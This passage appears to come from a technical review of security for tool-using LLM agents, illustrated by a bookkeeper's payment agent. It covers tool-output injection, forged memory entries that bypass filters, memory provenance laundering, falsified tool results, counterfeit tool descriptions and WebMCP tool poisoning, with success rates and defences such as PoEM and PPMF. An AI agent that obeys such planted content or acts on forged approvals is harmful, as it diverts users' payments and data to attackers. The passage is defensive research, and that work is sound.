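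In the false-error attack, a tool returns an error message with instructions the agent must supposedly follow to get its result. In the user-impersonation attack, the tool's output is written as a message from the user with a more urgent task. In the tool-transfer attack, the output names another tool as this one's replacement, and that tool does the harm. The table gives the share of attack instances that succeeded.

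| Model | False error | User impersonation | Tool transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 35.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 63.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 68.6% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9% | 34.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3% | 65.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.9% | 46.9% | 87.5% |
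| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 39.2% | 45.7% | 53.8% |

The tool-transfer column measures a milder harm than the other two. The replacement tool asked for information it didn't need, such as the model's name, and the attack counted as a success if the agent supplied it. Agents gave such information 76.5% of the time even without a transfer, so the transfer lowered the rate. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a command inside a tool's output, but it usually followed a notice that a tool had moved. This is consistent with models learning to resist particular forms of attack, though the difference in harm may explain some of the gap.

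In all three tests, the agent had no genuine version of the malicious tool to choose instead. When a genuine tool was available and the malicious one relied only on having a similar name, the false-error attack succeeded in 14.6% of instances on average, partly because agents often picked the genuine tool.

Zhang and colleagues infer that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits that pattern, but GPT-5 fits it less well. GPT-5 completed nearly as many user tasks under attack as DeepSeek-V3.1 (84% against 86%), with a much lower overall attack success rate (37% against 61%).

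They also tried the defence MCIP, a classifier trained to recognize risky exchanges with tools. It cut average attack success from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 57% to 49%. A false error is hard to catch with any check made before the agent calls the tool, because the tool's name and description can be accurate and the error appears only after the call.

### Forged memories

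A forged memory entry has an advantage over a forged message because it looks like something the agent has already accepted. Patlan and colleagues tested the difference with CrAIBench, a set of 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attacks. They delivered the same core text either through the data an agent read or as a record of its past actions. The version in the data had a persuasive wrapper that used the user's name, while the one in memory had only a neutral introduction. Attacks through memory were more effective on all four models tested. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of them, they succeeded 55.1% of the time, while attacks through data almost never succeeded.

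Warnings in the system prompt helped much less against forged memories than against ordinary injections. The best of three prompt-injection detectors missed about half of the forged memories, probably because such detectors look for commands. Fine-tuning on examples of the attack worked far better. It cut the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 85.1% to 1.7% across 121 attacks, and the model completed slightly more of its normal tasks than before. However, the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test, and the tasks took only one step.

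A forged record can be as small as a note that a check has already been done. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called FARMA. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory adds three entries, in the style of the agent's decision log, stating that earlier components have validated a data source. Ten more entries follow, each citing the growing number of "prior runs" as precedent. The repetition makes the agent more likely to retrieve a forged entry. It also defeats defences that look for outliers, because the forged entries become the majority.

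The researchers ran each task with an empty memory and again with a poisoned one, 50 times per combination of model, task area and defence. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent behaved safely with the empty memory and unsafely with the poisoned one. An agent importing medical records skipped validation in 100% of trials on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-4o-mini, a question-answering agent skipped its checks in 52% of trials and a shopping agent in 48%. Those two agents had other evidence to consider, whereas the medical agent had a yes-or-no choice and little besides its memory to go on, which looks closer to the situation of an agent approving a payment.

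Karamchandani and colleagues answer the attack with SENTINEL, a filter on what enters memory. Four of its layers check for forbidden words, the declared source and similar signs. FARMA gets past them because the attacker avoids the words and declares the source to be the agent itself. The fifth layer scores each entry on five signals $s_1,\dots,s_5$: a source that doesn't match the content, claims of more prior runs than memory contains, a high density of stock phrases, implausibly perfect records, and typical opening formulas. It rejects the entry if

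$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{5} 0.2\,s_i > 0.5$$

SENTINEL cut attack success to 0% for the medical and shopping agents and to 6% for the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But the list of stock phrases came from FARMA's own templates. Karamchandani and colleagues report that the fifth layer gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the signals and paraphrased.

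Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, confirmed how weak it is. They rebuilt the scoring layer and ran 300 trials per model with reworded forgeries. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 295 times without a defence and 300 times with SENTINEL. On the small Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded 133 times either way. SENTINEL also cost the agent 33% of its legitimate shortcuts, because some of the genuine notes in this test read like an audit log, as the forgeries do. Signing each entry cryptographically didn't help, since the attacker in this scenario controls a plugin with permission to write, and its forgeries carry valid signatures. (Rahman and Kim take the Llama result to mean that stronger models are easier to fool. Patlan and colleagues found the reverse, and with three or four models in each study, neither trend is worth much.)

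Their alternative, PoEM, ignores the wording of memories and keeps a separate ledger of safety steps that actually ran. Only the harness's own code can write to the ledger. Each event records an action $a_i$, the subject $x_i$ it concerned and a step number $n_i$, followed by a code

$$m_i = \text{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, n_i \,\|\, m_{i-1})$$

which only the holder of the secret key $k$ can compute. Every code depends on the previous one, so altering an old event breaks the chain. When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, the harness looks for a matching event about the same subject in an unbroken chain. If there isn't one, the step runs.

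PoEM reduced the attack to 0 successes in 300 trials on all three models and never blocked a legitimate shortcut. This result follows almost directly from the design, so the assumptions behind it matter more than the number. The key must stay secret, and the harness must route every dangerous decision through the check. Records of past events also need an expiry date if the facts can change. Repeating the safety step every time also stopped every attack, but Rahman and Kim dismiss that option because it gives up all the saved work. It might still be acceptable for a firm that pays a few dozen invoices a month.

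### Memories that lose their source

An attacker may not need to write to an agent's memory directly, because many agents save a summary of a session instead of a transcript, and the summary can keep a claim while dropping its source. For example, a web page suggests resuming a certain workflow in future, and the agent's notes record that the user has a workflow to resume. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 96 malicious cases built on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agent security. Depending on the model that wrote them, between 95.8% and 100% of summaries presented outside content as the user's history or as something with similar authority. Immediate attacks still often failed. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the summaries, only 8.3% led to an unauthorized action, but 99% of the memories had lost their source and remained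 available for later tasks.

The proposed remedy, a firewall called PPMF, has the harness store the source of each memory in fields that the model can't write. It ranks sources from lowest to highest as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a claim $q$ in a memory $m$ rests on a set of observations $\text{supp}(q)$, then

$$\text{auth}(q,m) \preceq \min_{o_i \in \text{supp}(q)} \text{auth}(o_i)$$

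so a summary can never have more authority than its least trusted ingredient, unless the harness has recorded a confirmation for that user, target and kind of action. Before each tool call, the firewall finds the memories behind the arguments and compares their rank with the risk. A search needs a source ranked external or higher, so a web page can support one but a memory of unknown origin can't. Payments, sent emails and password changes need a user-confirmed source.

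Without a defence, unauthorized actions ran in 93% of 30 synthetic attacks and 49% of 96 attacks based on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-14B writing the summaries. A filter for typical injection phrases changed neither figure. PPMF blocked all unauthorized actions and allowed every action the user had confirmed. But when there were 20 decoy memories and only ten memories were retrieved, it allowed 79% of confirmed actions, because the confirmation was sometimes not among the ten.

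Security depends on accurate labels. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they understated the risk of 10% of actions, 11.2% did.

PPMF needs to know which observations a summary drew on. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, estimate this by giving every link from an older entry $p$ to a new entry $c$ a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

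$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

Repeated summarizing can make an attacker's text harder to trace. In one test schedule, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would lose track of the attacker's text at that link. If no parent passes the threshold, the system trusts the entry by default, so an attacker who can lower the scores benefits. Deployments can reverse that default, but they would get more false alarms.

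Attacks succeeded on all six deliberately vulnerable banking tasks with no defence or with signatures alone, and on none with MemLineage. The test is small, but MemLineage's policies suit the payment agent well because they can name the sources allowed to supply each argument of a tool call. Ouyang and Hou's example policy lets a trusted bill determine who receives a payment. The bookkeeper's firm should not copy that part, because a fraudster would forge the bill.

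### The forged approval in the payment log

In the forged-approval case, the payment agent reads in the invoice email that the bookkeeper has approved payment to a new account. The lookup then returns the old account, but the false approval seems to explain the difference, so the model requests payment to the new account. A filter that looks for commands would miss the forged record because it contains none. PPMF, if extended from memories to the current context, would refuse the payment because the only support for the new account is external.

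A complete log of the session would contain these entries in order:

1. The bookkeeper's request, under the user role, with no mention of a new account.
2. The call to the email tool and its full output, including the supposed approval.
3. The account lookup and the number on file.
4. The payment call, with a different number.
5. The receipt, and the agent's closing message to the bookkeeper.

An investigator could see that the approval arrived inside an email and that the user interface recorded no confirmation before the payment. A shorter log that kept only tool calls and their arguments would be much less useful, because it would show an authorized agent making a well-formed payment but not why the account changed. A log that also kept the agent's closing message might be worse, because the agent could report, consistent with what it had read, that the bookkeeper approved the change.

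If the agent saved the approval as a note and paid a month later, the log of the second session would show a memory, a lookup and a payment. The note might even carry a valid signature, since the agent did write it. To trace it back to the email, the investigator would need a record of the note's sources from when the agent saved it.

A ledger like PoEM's could show that no confirmation took place, but only if every method of confirming is recorded in it. If the bookkeeper sometimes approves changes by phone, a missing entry is a good reason to hold the payment but doesn't prove fraud. Each entry must also name the account as well as the supplier, or last month's genuine confirmation would cover this month's false account. If the harness asked for confirmation and the bookkeeper clicked yes because they trusted the agent's explanation, the ledger would contain a real approval of a fraudulent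 payment. Xu and colleagues say their firewall doesn't cover that case and leave it to the design of the confirmation screen.

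## How replaced tool outputs change the agent's decisions

The forged approval left evidence in the log because it arrived inside an email. If the account lookup itself returns the attacker's number, the agent does its job correctly and still pays the attacker. A complete log then contains only normal-looking entries: the bookkeeper's request, a correct call to the right tool, a reply in the usual format and a payment to the account in that reply.

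### Four routes to a false result

An attacker who runs the server behind a tool, or has broken into it, can return anything. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, gives the example of a server that replaces "true" with "false" in the result of a safety check, which leads the agent to a wrong decision. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), a study of how tool-using agents fail, included malicious tool providers in its tests.

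An intermediary, such as a relay that resells access to models, can change a genuine tool reply before it reaches the model. A tool can also return correct results until some condition is met, such as a payment above a certain sum, so a trial run doesn't reveal the attack. An attacker can also change the data a tool reads instead of the tool itself. This isn't strictly substitution, but the agent receives the same wrong result.

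Different routes for replacing a tool output need different defences. For example, a signature on each result would expose a change made in transit, but not a false value from the server that signs it.

*ToolJack* (March 2026), from the AI security company Preamble, demonstrated interception on a real product. Anthropic's Claude Desktop app can read the user's browser through an extension, and the app and extension exchange messages through a relay server. Working only on his own machines, the researcher took the user's login credentials from a compromised computer and used them to impersonate the extension. The relay checked which user was connecting but not which device, and the tool results weren't signed. In one test, the user had four browser tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both fake, and summarized pages that didn't exist.

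The attack works only if the attacker has already compromised one of the user's machines. Such an attacker can read files and record keystrokes anyway, so Anthropic considered the finding outside Claude Desktop's threat model, which Preamble accepts as reasonable. But the stolen credentials also worked for the user's other devices, so an attacker who had compromised one computer could change what the agent saw on another.

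The researcher also planted instructions in the invented pages to make Claude run commands. He refined them through 14 variants, and Claude refused every time but still passed on the false content. The test covered one product and a limited set of attempts, but it suggests that a model that resists planted instructions very well can still have little protection against planted facts.

### How a false value travels through a task

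A false value can affect the payment agent in at least four ways:

- It fills an argument. The agent copies the attacker's account number from the lookup into the payment call.
- It selects a branch. The agent asks whether the firm has already paid an invoice, receives a false "no", and pays again.
- It ends a search early. The agent looks for credit notes from the supplier, receives an empty list and stops looking.
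- It becomes a premise in later steps. The agent uses a false exchange rate to work out what it owes, and then uses that sum to decide whether the account holds enough money for the next invoice.

The last of these is the hardest to trace. The agent calculated the sum in the payment call, so that sum appears in no tool output, and an investigator would have to repeat the calculation to find the error.

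In all four cases the agent's goal stays the same, and its next action may be what a careful agent should do with that information. A filter that searches for instructions therefore finds nothing. A check on whether the action serves the user's goal also passes, since the bookkeeper asked for a payment to this supplier. Even a system that keeps data strictly separate from instructions would pass on the false number as data.

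A defender could instead look for unusual tool outputs. Zavrak trained detectors on records of complete agent sessions, including some that were attacked. A detector given only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.917 when given the text of the calls and responses, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975.

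In one test run, the detector that scored 0.917 caught 82% of sessions in which only the outputs were false, but 37% of those in which only the inputs were false. According to Zavrak, the second figure is low because replacing a single value, such as a file path, barely changes the text. Swapping an account number is also a single-value change, so 37% may be the better guide here. The detector also flagged about 11% of honest sessions. The attacked sessions all came from one model and the honest ones from eight, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize that model's style. It also needs the whole session, so it can't detect the attack until after the payment has been made.

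### False results from intact tables

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured what agents do with false results when the truth is still within reach. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, gives an agent a question about a small data table, such as which store had the highest revenue. A tool $f$ receives the input $x$ and computes the correct result $o = f(x)$. A proxy then hands the agent

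$$\tilde{o} = P(f, x, o; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ specifies the change. If Store B earned $450,000, for example, the agent reads that Store A did. The format is normal, the tool reports success, and the table itself doesn't change, so an agent that goes back to the rows can find the right answer.

The numerical errors include multiplying a total, reversing the sign of a change, swapping names in a ranking, inverting a ratio, using the wrong denominator, leaving out a filter and converting units incorrectly. The semantic errors are attaching a correct value to the wrong thing, swapping the treatment and control groups, swapping column meanings, supplying an outdated data dictionary and retrieving misleading evidence. Many of these errors could also come from ordinary software bugs.

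The main test ran a GPT model in three common agent frameworks on 58 numerical and 60 semantic tasks. Each task ran once with genuine tool results and once with the proxy active.

| Framework | Success with genuine results | Success with the proxy | False answer accepted without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

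The last column counts only runs in which a false result reached the agent. That happened in only 86% of runs with LangGraph and AutoGen and 74% with smolagents, because agents sometimes used a tool that the proxy didn't target. The success rates cover all runs, so they somewhat understate the damage.

Tao and Yin also compared three models on a smaller set of 34 numerical and 24 semantic tasks. The success rates are averages over the same three frameworks.

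| Model | Numerical, genuine | Numerical, proxy | Semantic, genuine | Semantic, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |

Success on numerical tasks fell in all nine combinations of model and framework. Success on semantic tasks fell in eight. The exception was Claude with AutoGen, which did slightly better with the proxy than without it, but the difference is probably noise in a set of 24 tasks.

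Some errors misled agents far more than others. Average success was 50% for multiplied totals, 59% for values attached to the wrong name, and 96% for exchanged column meanings. An agent can sometimes spot a multiplied total because it looks too large. Swapping a name leaves the amount correct, so checking whether the number is plausible won't help. The false account number is the same kind of error, since it is a valid number that belongs to somebody else.

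### What a second attempt adds

The obvious remedy is to have the agent check tool outputs. Tao and Yin count a check only if the agent takes a new, relevant action after reading the false result, such as recomputing a total from the rows. A remark that the figure "may need verification" doesn't count. They record separately whether the agent's final answer was the false one, because an agent can check and still be wrong.

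The experiment compared four procedures on the 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph. The base agent works through the task once. Double-pass works through it twice, hides the first answer from the second run, and keeps the second answer. Verification-only gives the first answer to the second run as an untrusted claim and tells it to check the source data. Generic Guard gives both runs a checklist covering units, denominators, plausible ranges and whether each value belongs to the right name. The proxy changed one result per task and then stopped.

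| Procedure | Success with genuine results | Success with the proxy | Average time with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 99% | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Double-pass | 99% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification-only | 92% | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Generic Guard | 98% | 97% | 40 seconds |

Repeating the task worked at least as well as any instruction to be careful, probably because the proxy had usually made its one change during the first run. The agent then read genuine data on the second run, whether or not it was told to check.

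The low figure for verification-only warrants caution because the procedure also lost tasks when every result was genuine, and the automatic scorer seems to have undercounted its correct answers. When people scored 20 tasks by hand with the proxy active, verification-only got all 20 right, as did double-pass. The automatic scorer had given verification-only 16. The advantage of a second attempt is also less certain than it appears in the table. The original proxy sometimes changed the wrong number, and when Tao and Yin repaired it and reran 16 tasks, the base agent solved all of them, so a second attempt could not have improved the result.

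The outcomes changed when the proxy could alter results repeatedly. In 1,572 runs of the three two-run procedures, it altered each eligible result with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of those runs, the agent made a proper check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of the 101, every check had returned false data. Each of the other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the scorer could find the correct answer in only one of those 23, so they mostly don't show agents ignoring good evidence.

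At 100%, the scorer found no agent that accepted a false answer without checking. But between 3% and 38% of the runs that received false data still ended with the false answer, depending on the procedure and the type of task. A team that counted only unchecked acceptances would have missed these failures.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the evidence, using 24 questions about three public datasets on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The agent first received a false result and gave a wrong answer. It then either started afresh or reviewed its earlier work, and the harness reran the same query for it. Each condition was tested twice per question. The agent answered correctly in 48 of 48 fresh starts and 47 of 48 reviews when the new result was genuine, but in none of the 96 runs when it was false again.

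The agents could have avoided the 96 failures. The raw rows were intact, so an agent could have checked a false average by querying the sum and the count. The prompt included a warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate, but no agent that received the false result twice made a successful query of any other kind.

The experiment also shows how a test can make an agent seem harder to deceive than it is. Each tool result contained the value in three formats. When the proxy falsified all three, no agent answered correctly in the first stage, but when it falsified only one, 20 of 24 did.

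Tao and Yin distinguish three things that can make a check independent: not copying the earlier output, taking a fresh action, and consulting a different upstream source. ToxicBench counts only the first two towards a check, and all 133 of its original tasks reuse the same tables. It therefore gives good evidence that repeating a query isn't enough, but it doesn't measure how much a separate source would help.

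### Financial advisers that notice and carry on

A longer conversation might give an agent more chances to notice that something is wrong. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentDrift* by replaying ten users' 23-turn investment conversations on seven models. At every turn the agent looked up market data and news and recommended three to five stocks out of ten. Each conversation ran once with genuine data and once with false data, including manipulated risk scores and slanted headlines.

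With false data, the agents recommended stocks too risky for the user's stated preferences in 65% to 93% of turns. They already did so in 46% to 78% of turns with genuine data, largely because there were only ten stocks to choose from, so the false-data figures overstate the effect of the attack. The mismatches were more severe with false data for every model. In 69 of 70 conversations, the first unsuitable recommendation came in the first turn, and the agents didn't correct themselves later.

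A standard score for recommendation quality barely changed because it measures how well the stocks rank in general, not whether they suit the user. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score was 0.744 with genuine data and 0.723 with false data, so an operator who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

In 1,563 turns with false data, no agent openly questioned whether the data was reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the manipulated risk scores in about 5 of its 230 turns but still accepted them over its prior knowledge. Wu and colleagues note that this is expected, since developers build agents to base their answers on tool data.

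False memories contributed little to the agent's unsuitable recommendations. When the researchers falsified only the current turn's data and left memory intact, more than 95% of those recommendations still occurred. For this kind of agent, inspecting tool outputs as they arrive would probably help more than auditing its memory.

*Sell Me This Stock* (2026), a later version of the study, found that verification by the agent itself didn't help. When a prompt told the agent to verify its work, it read the same manipulated data again. A cross-check against what the model had learned in training flagged the false data in 99% to 100% of turns on a leading model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. The agent could detect false figures and still base its decision on them. A warning that only the model reads may therefore achieve little, so the harness has to act on it, for example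 by holding the payment.

A check outside the model can also fail if the attacker makes small changes. Wu and colleagues tried a monitor that raises an alarm if a reported risk score $\hat{r}$ differs from a reference score $r$ by more than a threshold, $|\hat{r} - r| > \tau$. With a threshold of one point on the five-point scale, it detected the full attack every time. It missed changes of one point or less, which still caused 61% of the full attack's effect on the recommendations. It also missed all slanted headlines, since they contain no score. Account numbers are easier to protect this way because a single wrong digit is a mismatch. But a model has probably learned something about large listed companies in training and nothing about a small supplier's bank account, so checking the account number against the model's own knowledge would be useless.

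### Tools that behave well until a condition holds

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that behave safely during a trial and cause harm later. Its benchmark, TRUST-Bench, has 1,970 episodes, in which the agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final call. A harmful tool looks the same as a safe one until the final call contains a certain combination of settings and omits certain safeguards. For instance, a search tool might turn harmful only if a call exports data with cross-checking switched off. Matched safe episodes keep the same task and tool but restore the safeguards. The harm comes from what the final call does, so the benchmark tests misplaced trust in a tool more than the effect of false values.

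Their defence, VISTA-Guard, scores the final call just before it runs. It converts the trial calls into counts of warnings, mismatches and changed identifiers, and adds a short description of the final call. A fine-tuned language model then assigns log-probabilities $s_{\text{high}}$ and $s_{\text{low}}$ to the labels "high risk" and "low risk", and the defence rejects the call if

$$r = \frac{e^{s_{\text{high}}}}{e^{s_{\text{high}}} + e^{s_{\text{low}}}}$$

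reaches a threshold fixed on the training data. To stop a defence from scoring well by rejecting everything, Yan and colleagues use the measure

$$G = \max(0,\; 100 - 2A - 1.5R)$$

where $A$ is the percentage of harmful calls accepted and $R$ the percentage of safe calls rejected.

The best version of the defence accepted 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of safe ones. Its average score was 84.2, but scores ranged from about 61 to 100 across five test groups. On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar tools, it accepted 2.4% of harmful calls but rejected 25.5% of safe ones, and its score fell to 56.9. A firm would probably switch off a defence that refused a quarter of its legitimate payments.

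Other methods did worse than VISTA-Guard. When GPT-5.4 judged the episodes, it accepted 22% of harmful calls and rejected 80% of safe ones, which gives a score of zero. Two existing defences, ToolShield and GuardAgent, accepted every harmful call in the main test. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 50.3 on the unfamiliar tools, not far behind VISTA-Guard. Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping an organized record of how the tool behaved. A model that saw only the final call rejected 89% of safe calls.

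But the defence works only if that record contains something suspicious. In Yan and colleagues' example, two of the three trial calls had already reported inconsistent checksums. A lookup server that returned the right account for every small invoice and a false one for a large invoice would leave a clean history, and the defence would have little to count. Yan and colleagues didn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. A good trial is weak evidence that the lookup for a large invoice will be correct, so the firm still needs a check at the time of payment.

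### Two hundred payments

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm makes 200 payments a month, looking up the account once before each, and an attacker alters the results of 2% of these lookups. With no check, $200 \times 0.02 = 4$ payments a month go to the attacker.

The harness could repeat each lookup on the same server and hold the payment if the answers differ. If each query independently had a 2% chance of being altered, both answers would be false in $0.02^2 = 0.04\%$ of cases. The attacker would receive $200 \times 0.0004 = 0.08$ payments a month, or about one a year. The harness would also hold about four good payments a month because only the repeat lookup was false.

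This is roughly the situation in which ToxicBench found that a second attempt helps, but it fits a random fault better than an attacker. Someone who controls the server would more likely pick four suppliers and return the same false number for them every time. The answers would then agree, and all four payments would go through even after ten repeats.

More generally, let $s$ be the share of false lookups that stay false when the harness asks again. After $k$ repeats, the expected number of payments to the attacker is

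$$L(k) = 4\left[s + (1-s)\,0.02^k\right]$$

If half of the false answers persist, one repeat reduces the loss from 4 to 2.04 and a second reduces it to 2.0008, but further repeats cannot bring it below 2.

Suppose the harness checks the lookup result against a separate list of supplier accounts. Staff confirmed each account by phone when first signing the supplier's contract, and they keep the list on a system that the lookup server can't reach. Assume a 1% chance that the attacker has also put the same false number there, and that 3% of the entries are out of date. On average, the attacker then receives $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$ payments, and the harness holds back about six legitimate ones ($196 \times 0.03$).

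| Check | Payments to the attacker | Good payments held |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| One repeat, random alterations | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| One repeat, same four suppliers every time | 4 | 0 |
| Ten repeats, same four suppliers every time | 4 | 0 |
| One comparison with the separate list | 0.04 | 5.9 |

The single comparison is better than ten repeats because the attacker has to succeed in two places. It requires about ten phone calls a month, four of which stop a theft.

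The result depends on the 1%, which a firm can easily get wrong. If the separate list copies the main records every night, a false entry in those records will be in both by morning. Two tools that read the same database will repeat the same error. If both replies reach the model through the same relay, the relay can change both. The harness should therefore compare the replies itself before anything goes to the model.

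The invoice is a second source that is easier to check. A mismatch between it and the lookup is a good reason to hold the payment, though the invoice shouldn't determine which account the firm pays. An attacker who controls only the lookup server can't change the account number printed on a genuine invoice. If the attacker also sends a forged invoice, the two can agree, and then only the separate list, or a call to the phone number recorded in it, would reveal the fraud.

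## Deciding which tools and content to admit

A firm can catch a false account number at payment by checking it against a separate list of supplier accounts. It can also act earlier, by deciding what may enter the agent's context. This decision, called admission, comes up when the harness connects to a server, when it offers one of the server's tools to the model, and each time a tool returns something.

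| Point | Procedure | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Check a signed statement about the server against keys the firm already trusts | A trusted signer vouched for this server | Whether the server is honest, or has been hacked since |
| Tool | Check the tool against a list of approved tools, and its definition and behaviour against the approved version | The firm approved this tool and it hasn't visibly changed | What the tool does with other inputs or out of sight |
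| Returned content | Run a detector or a relevance filter | The filter found nothing it had learned to reject | Whether the content is safe or true |

### Why a tool's description is not enough

An agent chooses among tools mainly by reading their descriptions. *ETDI* (2025), an early proposal for defending against counterfeit and altered tools, pointed out that standard MCP doesn't verify these descriptions. A server can also attach safety annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 400 servers from a registry of 24,135 and found that fewer than half started properly and 58.8% of the tools had no safety annotations.

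Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, measured how much an attacker can gain by rewriting a description. Their attacker publishes a counterfeit of a genuine tool in an open registry and has no access to the victim's agent. The aim is to find a description $d_t$ that solves

$$\max_{d_t}\; \Pr_{q}\big[\mathcal{M}(q,\, D \cup \{d_t\}) = d_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(d_t, d_b) \le \eta$$

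where $q$ is a user's request, $D$ is the set of other tools' descriptions and $\mathcal{M}$ is the agent's choice. The condition keeps the counterfeit close to the genuine description $d_b$.

A small model writes ten variations on the genuine description. Llama-3.3-70B, standing in for the victim's agent, then chooses among the tools for several requests. The small model revises its text using examples of versions that worked and a score for how natural each version reads. It makes large changes until a version works, and smaller ones after that. The process takes about four and a half minutes per task.

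The stand-in agent picked the counterfeit over the genuine tool in about 88% of tests with ten tools available and 80% with 20. The same descriptions also worked on four models not used to write them, in 74% to 92.13% of tests, with the highest rate for GPT-5. An exact copy of the genuine tool's description ought to win about half the time, since the agent would have no basis for choosing. The study measured only which tool the agent chose, and the researchers built no harmful tools.

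Screening tool descriptions hardly helped against optimized counterfeits. Five detectors flagged at most 4.25% of them, probably because an optimized description advertises the tool well without giving suspicious orders. Three of the five caught every description from a cruder attack that used an "important" tag. People did no better with the optimized counterfeits. When they ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), the genuine one averaged 4.03 and the optimized counterfeit 4.00. An approval box that shows the user a tool's description is therefore weak protection.

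An agent can also be led to call a malicious tool that doesn't compete with a genuine one. For *Les Dissonances*, a study presented in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues built tools whose descriptions claim that they prepare the input of a popular tool or process its output. They tested 66 real tools from two common agent frameworks and could insert a malicious tool into the workflow of at least 75% of them. One malicious tool was described as formatting queries for a YouTube search, but it could also change the search terms. A similar tool could claim to tidy up supplier names before the account lookup but swap in a different supplier, and the genuine lookup would then return the correct account for the wrong supplier. These descriptions can load from the attacker's server while the agent runs, so the model may read different text from what a reviewer approved.

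The payment agent can avoid most of this because it needs only three tools. Its developer can choose them by publisher and address, and the model never has to search a registry.

### Tools that change during a session

WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. Any script on the page, including advertising code from another company, can change the set of tools while the agent works. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker who controls such a script could do. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each worked on four tasks, including an online purchase and a driver update. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool and task data reached the attacker.

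| Attack | Average success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a genuine tool and register a false one under its name | 94% | 18% |
| Register the false tool before the genuine one | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool whose description calls it a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Put the same claim in a 1,203-word description | 36% | 85% |
| Combine a copied or replaced tool with such a description | 61% | 85% |

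Replacing a tool nearly always worked but usually broke the user's task, because the false tool returned nothing useful. Lee and colleagues note that a real attacker could return a plausible result. Adding a tool worked less often, but the user would usually see the task completed and have no reason to investigate.

Better models help with only some of these attacks. Claude never called the tool with the very long description, while Gemini called it in 72% of runs. False descriptions misled the newer models somewhat less often than they had misled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (59% against 74%). But the newer models did little better against replaced tools, where a model is given one tool with the expected name and has nothing to compare it with.

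It isn't clear how long the attacker has to act. In a separate timing test, replacing the tool always worked if it was done before the agent started, and never worked after the agent had fetched the tool list. This is hard to reconcile with the 94% result in the main test, where the replacement supposedly happened during the task.

The read-only hint also had uneven effects. In one scenario, agents called a tool with an official-sounding name in 87% of runs when the attacker added only this hint. In the broader test, a tool that relied on the hint succeeded in 6% of runs. The hint probably makes a tool more attractive mainly when the tool is already plausible.

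Lee and colleagues then tried two defences. To prevent replacement, the client tied each tool name to the website origin that registered it and refused the same name from any other origin. To counter misleading descriptions, it limited which data fields a third party's tool could receive. Each defence reduced the success rate of the attacks it targeted to 0%. The agents still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker, so a harness can prevent the harm even when the model chooses the wrong tool.

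The researchers simulated both WebMCP and the origin check. In a real browser, an embedded script normally runs with the origin of the page that embeds it, so a working version of the check would have to record which script registered each tool.

### Admitting a server

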